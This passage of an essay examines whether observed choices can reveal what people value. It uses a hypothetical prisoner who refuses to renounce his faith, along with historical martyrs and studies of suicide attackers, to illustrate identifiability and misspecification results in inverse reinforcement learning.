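| The court stops threatening his fellow believers | Little effect | Weaker refusal | Weaker refusal, if he was dying for their benefit |
| Nobody will ever learn what he answered | Little effect | Little effect | Weaker refusal, unless the reward is in heaven |
| He doubts the afterlife but not his duty | Little effect | Little effect | Weaker refusal, if the reward was in heaven |

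Only the top row has been tested at all directly, and the work of Ginges and colleagues favours sacred values there. But an economist could still reply that taking the money would bring disgrace, and count that as a cost.

### Martyrs, rescuers and hunger strikers

People who refused to renounce their beliefs resemble the prisoner more closely than soldiers in battle do. In 1415 the Council of Constance gave the Bohemian preacher Jan Hus several chances to recant. He refused each time and was executed. In the Nazi concentration camps, the SS offered to release Jehovah's Witnesses who signed a declaration renouncing their faith. Few signed, although those who refused had no assurance of surviving the camps.

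Every account fits the Witnesses, who had a value they would not trade, belonged to a close community under attack, and expected God to raise the dead. Such cases show that some people knowingly accept death, and that they can do so without being violent themselves, but they don't show which motive led them to it.

Thomas Cranmer, a former Archbishop of Canterbury, is more instructive because he wavered. Awaiting execution for heresy in 1556, he signed several recantations while submission might still have saved his life. The government decided to execute him anyway, and on the day of his execution, when submission could no longer save him, he publicly withdrew the recantations and said what he believed. An observer who took his signatures as proof that he had stopped caring about his faith would have badly misjudged him.

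In German-occupied Poland, people who hid Jews risked execution, and some hid strangers from another community. Neither fusion with a group nor shared ancestry explains this very well, which is the kind of gap Crimston and Hornsey have in mind. But the rescuers hoped to survive. A model with a finite penalty for death can account for them as it does for workers in dangerous jobs, if it counts concern for the person in hiding in place of the wage.

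Hunger strikers can stop at any time, so a forecaster has to predict a long series of choices. In 1981, ten Irish republican prisoners died in a strike for political status, after weeks in which each could have changed his mind. A hunger strike is also an appeal to other people. Whitehouse groups Gandhi's hunger strikes in the 1940s, which he survived, with other sacrifices that rallied mass support. Someone who starts a hunger strike may hope the authorities will give way first, so starting one doesn't prove a willingness to die.

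### How rare such people are

All of this can make self-sacrifice seem more common than it is. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2005), doubts Iannaccone's claim that plenty of people would die for a cause if somebody recruited them. He takes up Iannaccone's own question of why American opponents of abortion commit almost no terrorism. He argues more broadly that very few people with extreme beliefs make extreme sacrifices for them, so self-interest is a good predictor of how most of them behave.

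The rarity of suicide attacks supports his view. Whitehouse cites an estimate of 3,500 attacks over thirty years, or fewer than 120 a year in a world of several billion people. A system that always predicted survival would almost never be wrong about a person picked at random. Even Ginges and Atran, who reject self-interest as a framework, say in a later review that sacred causes move only some "usually small" part of a population to violence.

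Surveys give a very different impression. Whitehouse reports one of 2,438 people in 11 countries, in which 86.1 per cent said that they would die for their families before any other group. Some of them surely would, but hardly any will ever have to, so they risk nothing by saying so. A forecaster who believed them all would expect far more sacrifice than anyone observes. Caplan's objection is strongest against this sort of evidence.

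This argument is weaker in the prisoner's case. The court tried him because he had already shown that he took his faith seriously, perhaps by paying last year's fine, so he was not a random member of the population. The relevant rate is the share of people like him who refuse in a situation like his, and among the Witnesses in the camps that share was high. A low rate in the general population is a good reason to start with a low prior, but that prior should then be updated on what the prisoner has already done.

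### The dispute over suicidal motives

A more radical objection is that many supposed martyrs sacrificed nothing. The criminologist Adam Lankford argues that many suicide attackers were suicidal people who chose a form of death that their community would honour, and that others were coerced. In Whitehouse's summary, Lankford sees such an attack as an escape from a personal crisis rather than a sacrifice for a cause. Lankford also contrasts the attackers with soldiers who die saving their comrades. The soldiers usually act in a split second and hope to live, whereas the attackers plan their deaths well in advance.

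Whitehouse thinks the contrast is less clear than it looks. He cites a calculation that people had about a one in ten chance of surviving the act that earned them the Victoria Cross, the highest British award for bravery. The volunteers in Misrata also had time to reflect, and he thinks they were prepared to die but not suicidal.

Other critics have focused on Lankford's data. Qirko concludes that attackers appear no more suicidal, on average, than anyone else. He quotes a member of Palestinian Islamic Jihad who said that his organisation would reject a volunteer if there were even a one in a thousand chance that he was suicidal. The organisation had a strong motive to say this, since a martyr is more valuable to it than a man in despair. A summary of Iannaccone's working paper goes further, stating that studies refute the idea that religious self-sacrifice comes from depression or other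 forms of irrationality.

Whitehouse calls the debate unresolved but reports a consensus among researchers that social and organisational factors explain most suicide attacks. Lankford could be right about a substantial minority of attackers even if he is wrong about most. Better data will be hard to get, because researchers cannot interview attackers who died, and those who failed may be unable or unwilling to describe their motives accurately.

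His argument matters for prediction because despair and coercion require different corrections to the model than faith does. For a suicidal person, the system assigns the wrong utility to staying alive. For a coerced person, its list of outcomes omits what somebody will do to him or his family if he disobeys. Adding a large term for faith would make the system predict both deaths correctly but attribute them to the wrong motive.

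Hus, unlike the attackers, could have lived if he had recanted, and nothing suggests that he wanted to die. We can tell the possible explanations apart in the prisoner's case by asking what he would do if the court withdrew its demand and let him leave. If he was dying only for his faith, he would go home.

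## Why behaviour alone does not settle what someone values

Asking whether the prisoner would go home if the court dropped its demand separates devotion from despair, but he would be glad to go home under several different explanations of his refusal. He may put his faith above his life, expect a reward after death, think the court is bluffing, misunderstand what it wants from him, or fear what other believers will do to his family if he gives in.

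These explanations can match his behaviour exactly. Suppose five men would each lose 10 by dying, and β is 1. The first would lose 12 by renouncing his faith, as the prisoner did earlier. The second would lose nothing by renouncing, but sees a 6 per cent chance of an afterlife worth 200, open only to those who refuse. The third would lose 3 by renouncing, but sees only a 10 per cent chance that the court will carry out its threat. The fourth has no objection to renouncing, but mistakes the paper for a confession, and thinks that signing it carries a 60 per cent risk of execution and refusing a 40 per cent risk. The fifth has no objection either, but expects his neighbours to make his family suffer if he renounces, which he counts as a loss of 12. Each man values refusing 2 more than signing, so all five are equally likely to refuse.

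For each of them, refusing is worth 2 more than renouncing, so each has an 88 per cent probability of refusing. The table shows how four changes in the situation affect that probability.

| Why he refuses | The court proves that it executes everyone who refuses | He stops believing in an afterlife | A clerk explains the paper | His family escapes abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He puts faith above life | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
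| He expects an afterlife | 88% | 0.005% | 88% | 88% |
| He thinks the court is bluffing | 0.09% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| He takes the paper for a confession | 2% | 88% | 0.005% | 88% |
| He fears for his family | 88% | 88% | 88% | 0.005% |

An observer who watched a hundred refusals under the original conditions could work out that the gap is about 2, but not where it comes from. To predict what happens when conditions change, the observer has to know which man is on trial.

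### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell's warning about degeneracy includes the extreme case of a reward function that is zero everywhere. An agent with this reward function values no outcome over any other, so whatever it does is optimal. A zero reward is therefore consistent with the behaviour of a martyr, a man who recants and a man who tosses a coin.

The Boltzmann rule excludes a zero reward for the prisoner, since he would then refuse half the time, but he actually refuses 88 per cent of the time. An observer can still make the rule fit by giving each action a reward equal to the natural logarithm of its probability, as Rawat and Rust and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) both point out. For the prisoner, the rewards are −0.13 for refusing and −2.13 for renouncing, and the formula then gives 88 per cent. The observer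 gains no insight from this, because the same method fits any behaviour.

Only the gap between the two rewards matters. Rewards of −10 for dying and −12 for renouncing fit the prisoner's choice, but so do +2 and 0, which would mean that he wants to die and doesn't mind renouncing. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives a simpler example, in which someone who moves from A to B may like B or dislike A.

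Choices that unfold over several steps leave more room. An observer can attach a number Φ, called a potential, to every state, with zero for states that end the process, and then change each reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the present state, a the action, s′ the next state and γ the discount on later rewards. This is potential shaping. Along any path that ends, the added terms cancel out except at the start, so all the paths from one starting point gain or lose the same amount and the agent has no reason to choose differently. Suppose the prisoner starts at home, where the potential is 0, and the police bring him to court, where it is −12. With γ at 1, the rewards change as follows.

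| Step | Original reward | Reshaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| The police bring him to court | 0 | −12 |
| He refuses and dies | −10 | +2 |
| He renounces and lives | −12 | 0 |

According to the reshaped figures, he dreads coming to court and somewhat likes being executed. But the original and reshaped columns each total −10 if he refuses and −12 if he renounces, so his behaviour can't be evidence for one column over the other.

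In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much remains unknown about an agent's reward function even with unlimited data of different kinds. If an agent always takes the best action, its choices show what it prefers but not by how much. A Boltzmann-rational agent reveals more, because how often it chooses a worse option shows how close the options are in value. If the observer knows β, such an agent's policy determines the reward function except for potential shaping and, when an action can have several outcomes, how the reward is divided among them, since behaviour reveals only their average reward.

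Suppose the court pardons, at the last minute, one in ten of those who refuse to renounce their faith. A man who loses 10 by dying and nothing by being pardoned has an expected loss of 9 from refusing. A man who loses nothing by dying and 90 by being pardoned also has an expected loss of 9, so the two behave identically in this court. If each would lose 12 by renouncing his faith, both refuse. But if the court began to pardon everyone, the man who fears death would still refuse, while the other would renounce his faith to avoid the pardon.

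The data do not exclude the second man, though nobody would take him seriously. Skalse and colleagues prove that whenever the odds of an action's outcomes change, rewards that fitted the old data perfectly can imply any average reward for that action under the new odds. Their proof lets rewards depend on how an action turns out. If rewards depend only on the state and the action, this particular ambiguity disappears.

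That restriction creates another problem, because the reward assigned to an action can reflect the conditions under which the person was observed. Consider a believer who attends forbidden services one week in twenty because the police raid them. The logarithm trick gives attending a reward of −3 and staying away a reward of −0.05. If the raids stop, a system that uses those rewards will still predict attendance one week in twenty, because it has treated the danger as a dislike of services. Rawat and Rust give the example of an autonomous vehicle that learns from city traffic and fails in the countryside for a similar reason.

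This ambiguity does not matter if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result in the intended use. For example, a system that only has to predict how often the prisoner refuses in the same court under the same rules can use any of them.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

These results all assume that the observer knows the behavioural model. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

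Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy. Such a planner would make the prisoner refuse no matter what he valued, so his refusal is consistent with both a reward function of zero and one that puts survival above everything.

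Armstrong and Mindermann describe two other contrived pairs. In one, each action the person takes earns a reward of 1, every other action earns nothing, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. In the other, both the reward and the planner are reversed, so the person dislikes everything he does and always picks what he likes least. Reversing both parts of any sensible explanation also produces one that predicts the same behaviour. For example, a man who prefers to renounce but reliably acts against his own preferences would refuse, just as a devoted man who reasons well would.

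More observation does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. A system built on the self-preservation assumption could therefore keep that assumption however many times the prisoner refused, by adjusting the planner, its model of how the prisoner turns values into actions. It could conclude that the prisoner puts survival first but reasons badly whenever religion comes up.

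Every such pair reproduces the complete policy, so the pairs all give the same forecasts, but they differ on what would be good for the person. A patient who refuses a transfusion may be acting on his values, or he may value his life above everything and be making a terrible mistake. A machine built to help him would respect his refusal in the first case and overrule it in the second. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, without assumptions about the planner, any course the machine takes will have a shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible one under some compatible reward function. They treat this as a case of David Hume's point that facts alone never establish what ought to be.

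Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the contrived pairs, even though these pairs look needlessly complicated. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Applying a planner to a reward function produces the policy with very little extra code, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. The contrived pairs consist of the policy plus a few short instructions, so they are about as simple as any compatible pair can be. Reversing both halves of a sensible pair also takes almost no code, so simplicity can't distinguish a reward function from its opposite.

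They also argue that the sensible explanation is much longer than the contrived ones, because it has to specify every human bias in detail. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers. A full explanation would have to include the size of the shift, whom it affected, and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, which they support with examples but do not prove.

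They acknowledge a weakness in the argument. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true explanation of human behaviour is a single character. They therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations like reversing a sign are short, but there is no settled definition of a reasonable language. Still, anyone who designed a language to favour the true explanation would already have to know that explanation. They also consider measures that count a program's running time as well as its length, and find that these don't rule out contrived pairs either.

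Simplicity is more useful once we have a model of how a person's values lead to actions. Shehab and colleagues assume such a model and look for the reward function that changes least often over time, or that needs the fewest underlying features. For a prisoner who refuses every morning for a month, their approach would favour one steady commitment over thirty separate whims. But because it assumes how he reasons, it would not reveal whether he is devoted and reasons well, or is not devoted and reasons badly.

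In practice, it is hard to decide how much error to allow for. A driver who leaves off his seat belt rarely wants to be killed, but a model that makes no allowance for mistakes has to treat driving without a belt as something he values enough to risk his life for. A model that allows for mistakes can attribute his choice to carelessness, but it can then also attribute the prisoner's refusal to panic. Somebody has to decide which actions to count as mistakes, and neither man's behaviour settles that.

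### Separating beliefs from values

Even with a perfectly rational agent, an observer has to separate what the agent wants from what it expects, because opposite desires can lead to the same action when combined with different beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice holds a full house, kings over tens, and calls Bob's bet. Only a pair of tens in Bob's hand can beat her. She may want the money and call because he is unlikely to have that pair. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and call because his confidence has convinced her that he has it.

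In Rawat and Rust's account of the general problem, an agent's behaviour depends on its rewards, its beliefs about where each action leads and how heavily it discounts the future. An observer can't work out all of these unknowns from behaviour alone, so some have to be assumed.

The usual assumption about beliefs is rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. The observer can then estimate the probabilities from data and treat the beliefs as known. Suppose the court has executed everyone who ever refused. A system that assumes rational expectations will treat the man who thinks the court is bluffing as if he knew this. From his 88 per cent chance of refusing, it will infer that renouncing would be a loss of 12 to him, when the true figure is 3. It will then predict that he will still refuse after watching an execution, when he will almost certainly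 renounce. The assumption is even less useful for beliefs about an afterlife, because nobody has data from which to estimate the probability of one.

Analysts sometimes make the opposite assumption, treating rewards as known and inferring beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe work by Axel Anderson and colleagues on professional tennis players. The researchers assumed that a server wants to win the game, assigned a reward of 1 to a win and 0 to a loss, and inferred from serve directions how players thought each kind of serve affected their chances. They concluded that distorted beliefs explained why the players served less well than they could have.

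That assumption is safe in tennis. The corresponding assumption about the prisoner is that he wants only to survive. If that were true and he expected no afterlife, he would be more likely to refuse than to sign only if he thought signing was more dangerous. By this reasoning, every martyr has misjudged which option is safer. The system would mistake a difference in values for a gap in the prisoner's information, and the court might respond by explaining the penalty to him again.

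Once beliefs and discounting are known, one more assumption can determine the rewards. Economists often fix the reward for one option in each situation, which they call an anchor, and work out the others from it. If the observer correctly fixes death at −10, the gap of 2 puts renouncing at −12. If the observer treats compliance as neutral and fixes renouncing at 0, death gets +2. Another convention makes the rewards in each situation sum to zero, which gives +1 for death and −1 for renouncing. All three sets of rewards fit the prisoner's behaviour perfectly.

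They part company when the court adds an option. Suppose it offers him exile, and the observer knows from other evidence that exile costs him 5. With death at −10 and renouncing at −12, he accepts exile 99 per cent of the time. With death at +2 and renouncing at 0, the forecast is that he accepts less than once in a thousand times and usually chooses to die. Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous" for this reason. (*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* adds that if the behavioural model is wrong, the recovered reward may not be the person's own even with an anchor.)

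Anchors work best where one option has an obvious value. Rawat and Rust describe research by Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang on people who read serialised fiction one episode at a time. The researchers assigned a reward of zero to the decision to stop reading, with nothing to follow, which let them separate a reader's enjoyment of the present episode from the hope of better ones. Zero is a sensible value for putting down a story. Most models also treat death as an exit with nothing to follow, but giving it a value of zero, or any other value, assumes part of what the observer is trying to find out.

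### Choices that end the record

More data would help with some of these problems, but data on fatal choices are scarce. Most people never have to choose between their life and something they might value more, and those who choose death make no further choices to learn from.

Everyday caution does not show whether someone would give up their life for their faith. The hypotheses "life comes first" and "life comes first unless faith is at stake" both predict that the prisoner will look before crossing a road, see a doctor about a lump and step back from a cliff. Since each action is equally likely under either hypothesis, Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities unchanged. A system that starts with 1 per cent on the exception for faith will still have 1 per cent on it after ten thousand cautious days. An observer could easily mistake that record for overwhelming evidence that he would do anything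 to live.

The nearest formal result comes from Skalse and colleagues, who consider an agent that always acts optimally and therefore never enters certain states. From its behaviour, we can infer little about the rewards in those states except that they are not high enough to make going there worthwhile. A Boltzmann-rational agent would eventually try every action, so unlimited data would cover every situation it could reach. But no human lives long enough to do that, and a person can try a fatal action only once.

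No observer could measure the 88 per cent probability in one man if the court executes him at his first refusal. A single refusal is consistent with a gap of 2 or 20, and even a man with no preference would refuse half the time. An observer can pool the choices of many prisoners, but only by assuming that they have similar values and beliefs.

Pooling behaviour from many people also requires a record of those who died. If about 120 of a thousand men like the prisoner renounced and the rest died, someone who studied the survivors a year later would see only the 120. Their choices would all fit the self-preservation assumption, although most of the original thousand chose differently.

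Smaller sacrifices give some information, but they set only lower limits on how much someone values something. Suppose paying last year's fine for his faith was a loss of 2 to the prisoner. By paying it he showed, allowing for error, that renouncing his faith would have been a loss of more than 2. If he attended a service that carried a 1 per cent risk of execution, he showed that attending was worth more than an expected loss of 0.1. Both figures are far below the 10 that he loses by dying. Many people would pay a fine for their faith but renounce it to avoid execution, and until they face that choice they may behave just like people who would die for it.

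### Other situations and other observers

The most promising response to the formal results is to observe people in several situations. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016), the learner can redesign the agent's surroundings. If the learner can freely choose where each action leads, it needs only a few experiments to recover the reward function as fully as theory allows.

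Behaviour can sometimes identify a reward function when two agents share it but face different conditions or discount the future differently. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that if the two problems differ in the right way, at most one reward function fits both agents, up to an added constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact condition for when this works.

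These theorems answer much of the worry about potential shaping. The five refusers illustrate why, since four changes of situation were enough to tell them apart. But the theorems assume that rewards stay the same when the situation changes. If a crueller threat also makes renouncing worse for the person, the change of situation has altered the value the observer wanted to measure.

The observer also has to know how heavily people discount the future. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) reports a test in a toy environment with two experts whose discount factors were unknown. For any assumed discount factors, exactly one reward function, up to a constant, reproduced the experts' behaviour, but about 40 per cent of these reward functions did badly on new tasks. A learner could therefore find the only reward function that fits the behaviour under its assumptions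 and still be wrong.

Observing someone in more environments does not solve the problem of the unknown planner, the process that turns their values into actions, because the planner can include a separate mistake for each situation. The most informative experiments would also be unethical, since they would put people on trial for their lives under different conditions.

Armstrong and Mindermann say their theorem is no reason for despair. They hope that a few assumptions about planners and rewards would let a learner infer the rest from enough data. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which values people are likely to have, and observation alone can't supply them.

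One such assumption might be that a choice probably reflects a person's values if they stick to it after having time to think and being clearly warned of the consequences. This would often distinguish the driver from the prisoner. The driver usually puts his belt on when reminded of the danger, whereas the prisoner hears the sentence read out every morning and still refuses. It would misjudge some people, since people can persist in mistakes and can waver over their deepest commitments, as Cranmer did. An observer could also ask the prisoner for his reasons, if he has no motive to hide them.

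Models with strong assumptions have made successful predictions. Rawat and Rust cite field experiments in which a model fitted to a control group accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. They also report that a maximum-entropy model of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the routes in data the researchers had held back. These results suggest that inferring values is not hopeless. But researchers can check predictions about taxi routes against thousands of further trips, and they have no comparable data on people's choices between keeping their faith and staying alive.

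People understand one another well enough to live together, and often agree about who is being reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that their theorem applies to human observers too, so people who succeed must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. But they also cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and other work in which people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. Shared assumptions are therefore least reliable when the observer and the observed have different backgrounds. Another believer might well predict the prisoner's answer better than the judge would, even if both had watched him equally closely, because the believer would not start by assuming that everyone wants above all to live.

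## What a learner concludes when its model of people is wrong

When a machine that starts by assuming that everyone wants above all to live observes a martyr, it picks whichever of its explanations fits his behaviour least badly. With enough data, it treats that explanation as certain.

The statistician Robert Berk worked out in 1966 what happens to a Bayesian learner whose hypothesis space leaves out the truth. As independent observations accumulate, nearly all of its belief moves to the hypothesis whose predictions come closest to the true frequencies, or to several hypotheses if they tie. The closest hypothesis is the one with the smallest value of

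D(θ) = Σ p(c) · ln [p(c) / q(c | θ)]

where p(c) is how often people really choose option c, q(c | θ) is how often they would choose it if hypothesis θ were true, and the sum runs over all the options. Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the predicted frequencies are exactly right, and it becomes very large when a hypothesis gives a tiny probability to something that people often do.

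Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) note in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that many popular IRL algorithms skip the Bayesian calculation and choose the reward function that makes the observed behaviour most probable. With enough data, these algorithms reach the same hypothesis as the Bayesian calculation would.

### Random choice or a death wish

Suppose 100 prisoners like the one in the example come before the court, and 88 refuse to renounce their faith. The learner has no term for faith. It values renouncing and living at 0 and death at −10, and it can adjust only β, which cannot be negative.

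| β | Predicted refusals out of 100 | Divergence from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 8.43 |
| 0.1 | 27 | 0.83 |
| 0.01 | 47.5 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 50 | 0.33 |

The learner's best fit, though a poor one, is β = 0, which means that the prisoners choose at random. The 100 answers are more than 10²¹ times as probable at β = 0 as at β = 0.1, a difference too large for any reasonable prior to outweigh.

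If the learner uses the same β for everything the prisoners do, it now expects half of them to step in front of a moving cart, and half of them to leave a meal untouched when they are hungry. It also can't learn anything more about what they want, because at β = 0 every reward function makes every choice equally likely.

If an engineer lets β go below zero, the learner estimates it at −0.2, which predicts 88 refusals exactly. This value implies that the prisoners want to live but tend to choose whatever they like less, which is the reversed planner that Armstrong and Mindermann described. A machine built to help them would then do the opposite of what they chose.

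If the learner keeps β at 1 and can adjust only the value of death, its best fit is +2. This also predicts 88 refusals exactly, so the divergence is zero and no test on further trials in the same court would reveal a fault. But the learner has concluded that the prisoners prefer death to life by 2 units. If the court dropped its demand and opened the door, the learner would predict that 88 per cent of them would still choose to die, when in fact almost all of them would go home.

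More varied data would correct some of this. Suppose the record also contains 900 occasions on which the same prisoners could have stepped in front of a cart and always waited, so that overall they chose death in 88 cases out of 1,000. The learner that adjusts β now estimates it at about 0.23, and the one that adjusts the value of death estimates that at about −2.3. Both predict a fatal choice 8.8 per cent of the time in both settings, which is far too low for the court and far too high for the street.

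The two learners still disagree about choices that don't involve death. If a meal is worth 2 units more than going hungry, the learner with the low β predicts that the prisoners will eat it only 61 per cent of the time, because it models them as careless in every choice. The other correctly predicts 88 per cent, but it underestimates how much they mind dying. A household robot built on the first model would give too little weight to what people asked for, and one built on the second would take too few precautions.

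Adding more ordinary behaviour makes the learners' forecast for the court worse, even though their average accuracy steadily improves. With 9,900 safe crossings instead of 900, both learners predict that fewer than one prisoner in a hundred will refuse.

An early warning about this came in a 2017 essay by Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans, *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which argued that machine learning is good at predicting what can be observed, such as a person's next action, but much less reliable at inferring what can't, such as the preferences behind the action. A learner with the wrong model of people may predict well and still be badly wrong about their values, and the values are what matter once conditions change. The learner that inferred a death wish is an extreme case, since it predicts behaviour in court perfectly.

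### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Some mistakes about people do little harm, and Skalse and Abate set out to find which ones. They suppose that a learner has unlimited data and assumes one behavioural model, while the person follows another. The learner finds a reward function that would produce the observed behaviour if its model were right. Skalse and Abate then ask whether this reward function has the same best policies as the person's true one or, more demandingly, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

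The Boltzmann model works fairly well even when it is wrong. The learner identifies the best policies correctly as long as the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best action most often. It gets the whole ranking of policies right only if the person really is Boltzmann-rational, but the β it assumes can differ from the true one as long as both values are positive. If the prisoner's β is 1 and the learner assumes 0.5, it will infer from his 88 per cent chance of refusing that renouncing is worse than death by 4 units, when the true figure is 2. It overestimates how strongly he prefers death to renouncing, but is right that he prefers it.

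That learner succeeds because, unlike the learner that settled on β = 0, it can assign any value to renouncing. Skalse and Abate extend their results to learners that consider only some reward functions, but they assume that the true one is among them, and removing faith breaks that assumption.

The Boltzmann model also fails when people usually do something other than what they most want. Suppose fear makes seven out of ten devout prisoners sign, although every one of them would rather die than sign. The learner will conclude that these prisoners put life first. Cranmer's recantations could mislead it in the same way.

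The other two standard models tolerate less error. A learner that assumes maximal causal entropy, in which people pursue reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour, can give the bonus the wrong weight and still rank every policy correctly, but any other error can make part of the ranking wrong. Strict optimality tolerates no error. None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount rate or wrong odds for what an action leads to. The learner had the wrong odds in the case of the man who thought the court was bluffing, because it assumed that he expected to be executed.

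### How large the errors can be

Skalse and Abate's test fails a reward function that ranks one trivial pair of policies wrongly, just as it fails one that ranks everything backwards. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces the test with a measure of distance from 0 to 1. Two reward functions are at distance 0 if they rank all policies alike and at distance 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs are close to 0.5, which means they are largely unrelated. The distance also gives an upper bound on how much a person could lose if a machine pursued the inferred reward function instead of the true one.

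On this scale, a tiny change in behaviour can produce the largest possible error. A man who refuses 51 per cent of the time slightly prefers refusing, while one who refuses 49 per cent of the time slightly prefers renouncing. Their rankings are opposite, so the distance between them is 1. The error looks harmless here because neither man has a strong preference. For someone who refuses 88 per cent of the time, an error of two percentage points changes the inferred gap of 2 by only about 0.2.

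Skalse and Abate prove that requiring the rewards to have some minimum overall size doesn't rule out such cases. When a decision has several steps, potential shaping can make the rewards large while the part of them that affects the person's choices remains tiny.

An error in the discount rate, however small, can lead the learner to infer a reward function at distance 0.5 or more from the true one. Skalse and Abate proved this after supposing, in an earlier paper, that a nearly correct discount rate would give nearly correct results.

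A variant of the paper's example shows why. Suppose the prisoner can ask for a night to think before he answers. Under one account of his values, asking has no reward of its own. Under another, asking has a reward of 990, but the reward for any answer he gives in the morning is 1,000 lower. If he multiplies the next day's rewards by 0.99, the two changes cancel, since 0.99 × 1,000 is 990. A learner that assumes 0.99 therefore has no way to choose between the accounts. But if his true figure is 0.98, asking is worth 10 units more under the second account than under the first, and 10 units is as much as he loses by dying.

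Nobody would seriously propose that a night's delay is worth 990. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that theirs is a worst-case analysis, in which a learner can lose its guarantee because of one contrived pair of reward functions, even if it would do well for most people. They suggest that ruling out strange reward functions might help, but point out that the true one must not be ruled out with them. A modeller who finds martyrs strange may exclude the reward function that correctly describes them.

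Hong and colleagues prove a similar worst case in a different way. For any set of observations of a continuous choice, such as how hard to press a pedal, they show that there is a person whose behaviour is as close as you like to the learner's model, but about whom the learner's inference is still badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest error possible.

In their illustration, an agent picks a number between 0 and 1, and a hidden value determines whether it prefers low or high numbers. The agent behaves as the learner expects, except when the hidden value is very close to 0. It then very strongly prefers numbers in a tiny interval around the one the learner sees. The interval can be so narrow that it hardly affects the agent's overall behaviour, but it contains the learner's only observation. If that number is high, the learner infers that the agent prefers high numbers,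 when it actually prefers low ones.

Hong and colleagues think such a coincidence is unlikely in practice, because somebody has to design the quirk around the data. They also prove a more hopeful result:

average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person and the model

The divergence is the same quantity as in Berk's result, averaged over the situations the person meets. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of a choice responds to the reward behind it. The bound holds only if c is above zero throughout, a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, once a growing reward has made an action less attractive, further growth can't make it attractive again. Many natural biases satisfy the condition, although Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that doesn't.

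The bound is correct in the prisoners' case, but too loose to be useful. We can treat their faith as an unmodelled bias and let the value of death lie anywhere from −10 to 2. The condition then holds, but c is tiny, because a nearly certain forecast hardly changes when the utility behind it changes. The divergence is 8.43, as in the top row of the table, and the bound allows a squared error of about 20 million. The actual squared error is 144, because the learner infers +2 when the true value is −10.

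Skalse and Abate also object that the bound measures the gap between the numbers in two reward functions. When the numbers are small, the gap is small too, even if the functions rank everything in opposite orders. The bound also assumes that a single reward function fits the data best, which is seldom true. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

### Experiments with simulated mistakes

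Worst cases do not show how much a wrong model usually matters. This is difficult to test on real people, because a researcher can't assign someone a bias and has no independent record of what the person wants. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) therefore used simulated people in *Human irrationality*. They altered the standard equation for planning ahead one part at a time to produce agents that were short-sighted, too optimistic, too confident of their control over events, or unusually averse to losses.

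In one set of tests, the agents moved through 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and two actions. The learner had to work out which of 64 possible reward functions was the true one from at most 30 steps. Chan and colleagues scored it by the negative logarithm of the probability it finally gave to the true function, so lower scores are better and a confident mistake raises the score sharply. A learner that gave all 64 functions equal probability would score 4.16.

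When the learner treated biased agents as Boltzmann-rational, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. For example, a short-sighted agent walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond the distance it plans for. The learner assumes that the agent considered both, and infers that the nearby reward is at least nearly as good as the distant one.

The learner that inferred a death wish from 88 refusals has the same problem. Before the trials, it assigned death a value of −10 and correctly predicted that the prisoners would keep clear of moving carts. After the trials, it predicts that most of them would step in front of one, so what it learned made its prediction worse.

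An approximately correct model was often enough. When the learner had the right type of bias but the wrong strength, it usually did much better than with the Boltzmann model, and it also did better when it mistook one form of short-sightedness for another. By analogy, a modeller who includes faith but gives renouncing a cost of 11 instead of 12 predicts that 73 per cent of the prisoners will refuse. That is some way from 88, but a great deal closer than 0.005. (It is only an analogy, because Chan and colleagues tested errors in reasoning, and their learner always had the true values among its hypotheses.)

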